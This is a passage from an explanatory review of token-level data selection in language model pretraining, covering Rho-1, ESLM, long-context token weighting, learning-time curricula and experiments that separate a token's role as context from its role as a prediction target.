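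Selective training also raised the loss on the unselected tokens considerably. Suppose the loss is 0.1 nats lower on the selected 60% of tokens than after ordinary training, and 0.2 nats higher on the other 40%. The average loss is then 0.02 nats higher, even if the model is much better at mathematics. The accuracy gains therefore don't identify the tokens that lower average loss. They suggest that a model can answer mathematics questions well without some of the usual reduction in loss.

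*Rho-1* goes further and concludes that the unselected tokens harm accuracy, because accuracy rose as the loss on them rose. But this evidence comes from five checkpoints of a single training run, and almost anything that changed steadily during that run would correlate with accuracy.

The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion tokens. The researchers acknowledge that a much larger model may have enough capacity to learn the useful tokens without ignoring the rest. Using the 1.1-billion-parameter model as the reference for a 7-billion-parameter one raised average accuracy only from 43.5% to 44.4%.

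### Disagreement about which tokens to keep

Researchers have since applied the idea in other settings, including fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, describes methods based on a reference model as a substantial improvement over training on all the data, but this is a judgement about earlier results rather than a new test of selective pretraining.

*ESLM* (2025) argues that reference models take a lot of compute to train and may not generalize well. It instead scores tokens with the model being trained, keeps those with high loss or high uncertainty, and reports more efficient pretraining. In the four-token example, selecting by loss would keep the username and "derivative". The version of *Rho-1* without a special collection did nearly the opposite, discarding tokens on which its reference model was uncertain.

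The two rules may suit different stages of training. Early on, many high-loss tokens are ones the model hasn't yet learned to predict, while later a larger share may be unpredictable. A direct comparison would need to use the same model, text and amount of computation, and measure the loss on all held-out tokens as well as the selected ones.

#### Weighting tokens that need long context

In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) extended the context of Llama-3 8B, an open model, from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training it further on old books. They gave more weight to tokens whose loss with long context differed most, in either direction, from their loss with at most 8,000 tokens of context. For example, a character's name gets a high weight if the model can predict it only from a mention 10,000 tokens earlier.

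| Tokens used for training | Short questions (MMLU) | Long documents (LongBench) | Artificial long-context tasks (RULER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Top 20%, scored by the model itself with shortened context | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Top 40%, scored against the original model | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Top 40%, only where the original model does better | 64.1 | 40.3 | 77.7 |

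Training on the top-scoring 20% of tokens gave the best results on long documents and the worst on short questions. The scoring method causes part of this trade-off. For the first 8,000 tokens of a text, the long and shortened contexts are identical, so those tokens score zero and the model isn't trained on them. Scoring against the original model avoids this problem, and accuracy rose slightly on all three tests with that method.

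The rule in the last row is closest to excess loss, because it favours tokens that a reference model predicts better than the model in training does. Helm and colleagues used a reference model that could read only 8,000 tokens, so it couldn't identify tokens that depend on anything further back. The model trained with this rule was accurate on short questions but performed poorly on long texts, which is a clear case of a reference model's limits carrying over to the model it guides.

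### Choosing text by when the model learns it

Selective language modeling changes which predictions count. Wang and colleagues instead changed how often a model reads each sample, or passage of training text. They worked with whole samples because a model must process all the text before a token to predict it, so picking out single tokens is inefficient. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model with 290 million parameters and record its losses on a billion randomly chosen training tokens at many checkpoints.
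2. Fit a learning time to each token, as in their analysis of scaling.
3. Score each sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800.
4. Rank the samples and divide them into ten buckets.
5. Resume training at step 2,000, reading samples from the top buckets more often and samples from the bottom ones less often.

If the first run learned 300 of a sample's 1,000 tokens between steps 2,000 and 3,800, the sample would score 30%. With the new mixture, validation loss fell 11% faster, so a reduction that had taken 1,000 steps would take about 900. Training loss also fell faster, but it is a weaker measure because the two runs trained on different mixtures of text.

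The experiment shows that changing the mixture speeds up learning. It is less clear whether the learning times themselves are responsible. They differ between kinds of text, so the top buckets may have contained a better balance of books, code and web pages. One could check this with a third run that has the same balance but picks samples at random within each kind of text.

#### A mixture that changes during training

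In a second version, Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model from scratch on 5 billion tokens and kept adjusting the data mixture during training. They fitted a power law to the loss on each sample to predict how much it would fall next. After the first 1,000 steps, they trained the model more often on the samples with the largest predicted drops. It reached the same validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as with ordinary sampling.

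This version doesn't use data on when individual tokens are learned, so the speed-up is evidence for choosing text by its expected improvement but provides little evidence about whether tokens are learned in steps.

The predictions also require an earlier training run. If that run is as long as the one it speeds up, nine or ten later runs would have to reuse its results before the method saved any computation. The researchers point out that the curves only need to be fitted once, and many runs on the same text can then use them.

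#### A controlled version with arithmetic

The same idea worked much better on the artificial arithmetic problems that Wang and colleagues had used to study learning times. They first checked whether problems are learned in a stable order by training two models on different mixtures of easy and hard problems. For 5,955 problems that both models learned during the measured period, the two orders had a correlation of 0.87. The order was less consistent among problems learned late.

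They then resumed training at three points, each time moving 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from problems the model had learned long before to problems it was about to learn.

| Training resumed at step | Speed-up in reaching the target loss |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.3 times |
| 200,000 | 3.4 times |
| 300,000 | 5.6 times |

Adding problems from much earlier or later in the learning order had little effect and sometimes slowed training. When the added problems were well chosen, loss dropped earlier but no more steeply. This is good evidence that extra practice at the right time makes learning happen earlier, at least on this task.

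The gain on ordinary text is understandably much smaller. Each arithmetic problem has one answer, so researchers can pick exactly the problems a model is ready to learn, whereas a web page mixes tokens the model learned long ago with tokens it is about to learn and tokens it may never predict well.

Another arithmetic experiment shows why a token can matter after its loss has stopped falling. The researchers trained the model on wrong answers to problems it had learned early, which made up 5% of the training set. The model forgot some of what it had known, and its loss rose. Wrong answers to problems it never learned in the first run made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps. But reading the early problems less often does much less harm than wrong answers, as the successful runs had shown, because it doesn't teach the model anything false.

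### Two roles for every token

The methods so far evaluate training text by how well a model predicts its tokens, which leaves out each token's role as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* separates the two roles by using two copies of the training text, one that the model reads and one that it has to predict.

In ordinary training the copies are identical. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the researchers replace "France" with "Spain" in one copy or both:

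| Condition | Word the model learns to predict after "The capital of" | Context from which it learns to predict "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | France | The capital of France is |
| Target-only noise | Spain | The capital of France is |
| Context-only noise | France | The capital of Spain is |
| Standard noise | Spain | The capital of Spain is |

The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in the training text, either with random tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary or with predictable ones. To choose predictable replacements, they used a small language model to rank the possible next tokens and drew a whole word from those ranked 10th to 50th, which was usually plausible but wrong. They trained GPT-2-large from scratch on 9 billion tokens under each condition and measured its loss on clean held-out text. The damage is the increase in this loss compared with training on clean text.

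#### The reversal

When the noise appeared in both the context and the targets, random and predictable replacements did similar damage, even though random replacements were more harmful as targets and predictable ones more harmful as context.

The pattern held across almost all of the 19,531 passages in the test text. The model trained on noisy context did worse than the model trained on noisy targets on 95.1% of passages when the replacements were predictable, and better on 99.6% when they were random.

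A likely reason is that a random word such as "teapot" stands out after "The capital of", so a model can learn to ignore it. "Spain" looks like real information, and if the model uses it to predict "Paris", it learns a false connection or comes to rely less on the country's name.

To test newer models, the researchers trained SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 10 billion tokens, and trained existing Qwen3 models further on about a billion tokens. At a replacement rate of 10%, random replacements did 0.06 to 0.09 nats more damage than predictable ones as targets, and predictable replacements did 0.04 to 0.07 nats more damage than random ones as context. At a rate of 3%, the differences were 0.03 nats for targets and 0.01 nats for context.

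#### Fitting what comes before and after

A replacement can fit the text before it, the text after it, both or neither. In "The capital of Spain is Paris", "Spain" fits the text before it but not the text after it. The researchers made four sets of replacements to vary the two kinds of fit separately, choosing the candidates at each position from words of similar frequency. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B on each set, once with the noise in the targets and once with the noise in the context.

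Replacements that fitted the preceding text better did less damage as targets, whether or not they fitted the following text. As context, they did slightly less damage if they also fitted the following text and more damage if they didn't. The reversal therefore depends on replacements that fit the preceding text but are misleading as context for what follows.

Text written by a language model can cause the same problem. The researchers had GPT-2-medium continue human text for 32 tokens and then switched back to the original. When the model always chose its most probable next token, the inserted text had a mean loss of 1.2 nats, but it raised the loss on the next human token by 9.6 nats. Random tokens had a mean loss of 13.6 nats but raised the loss on that human token by 6.4 nats. In training, the generated text again did less damage than random tokens as targets and more as context. When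 it served as both, it did less damage overall.

#### What a token's own loss leaves out

A token's loss measures how hard it is to predict, but the model may learn more from using the token to predict later ones. Suppose a novel introduces a character called Tamsin Okoro. The loss on her surname is high at first mention and may stay high however long the model trains. But reading it lets the model practise reusing a name from earlier in the text, which lowers the loss on later mentions. In a table of loss contributions, the whole gain appears under the later mentions, although the model could not have practised this skill without the first.

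The researchers tested whether adjusting a token's own loss can repair the damage from predictable replacements. They removed the loss at every replaced token, as selective language modeling would do if it could identify the bad tokens perfectly. This repaired none of the damage. GPT-2 ended up slightly worse than with no correction, and SmolLM2 about the same. The misleading words remained in the context, and removing the loss also removed about a tenth of the prediction targets.

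They then kept all the losses and instead attached a marker to each replaced token, to flag it as unreliable context. This undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in SmolLM2. Markers at random positions in GPT-2 undid none of it, so the benefit came from marking where the replaced tokens were.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* tested these corrections only on predictable replacements. Removing the loss might work better on random strings, which do more damage as targets. *Rho-1* also excludes many tokens that are correct but irrelevant to its reference collection, so its gains in mathematics are compatible with the failure of masking here. That failure does mean that a model can still learn from bad tokens as context, even when a rule identifies every one of them and removes its loss.
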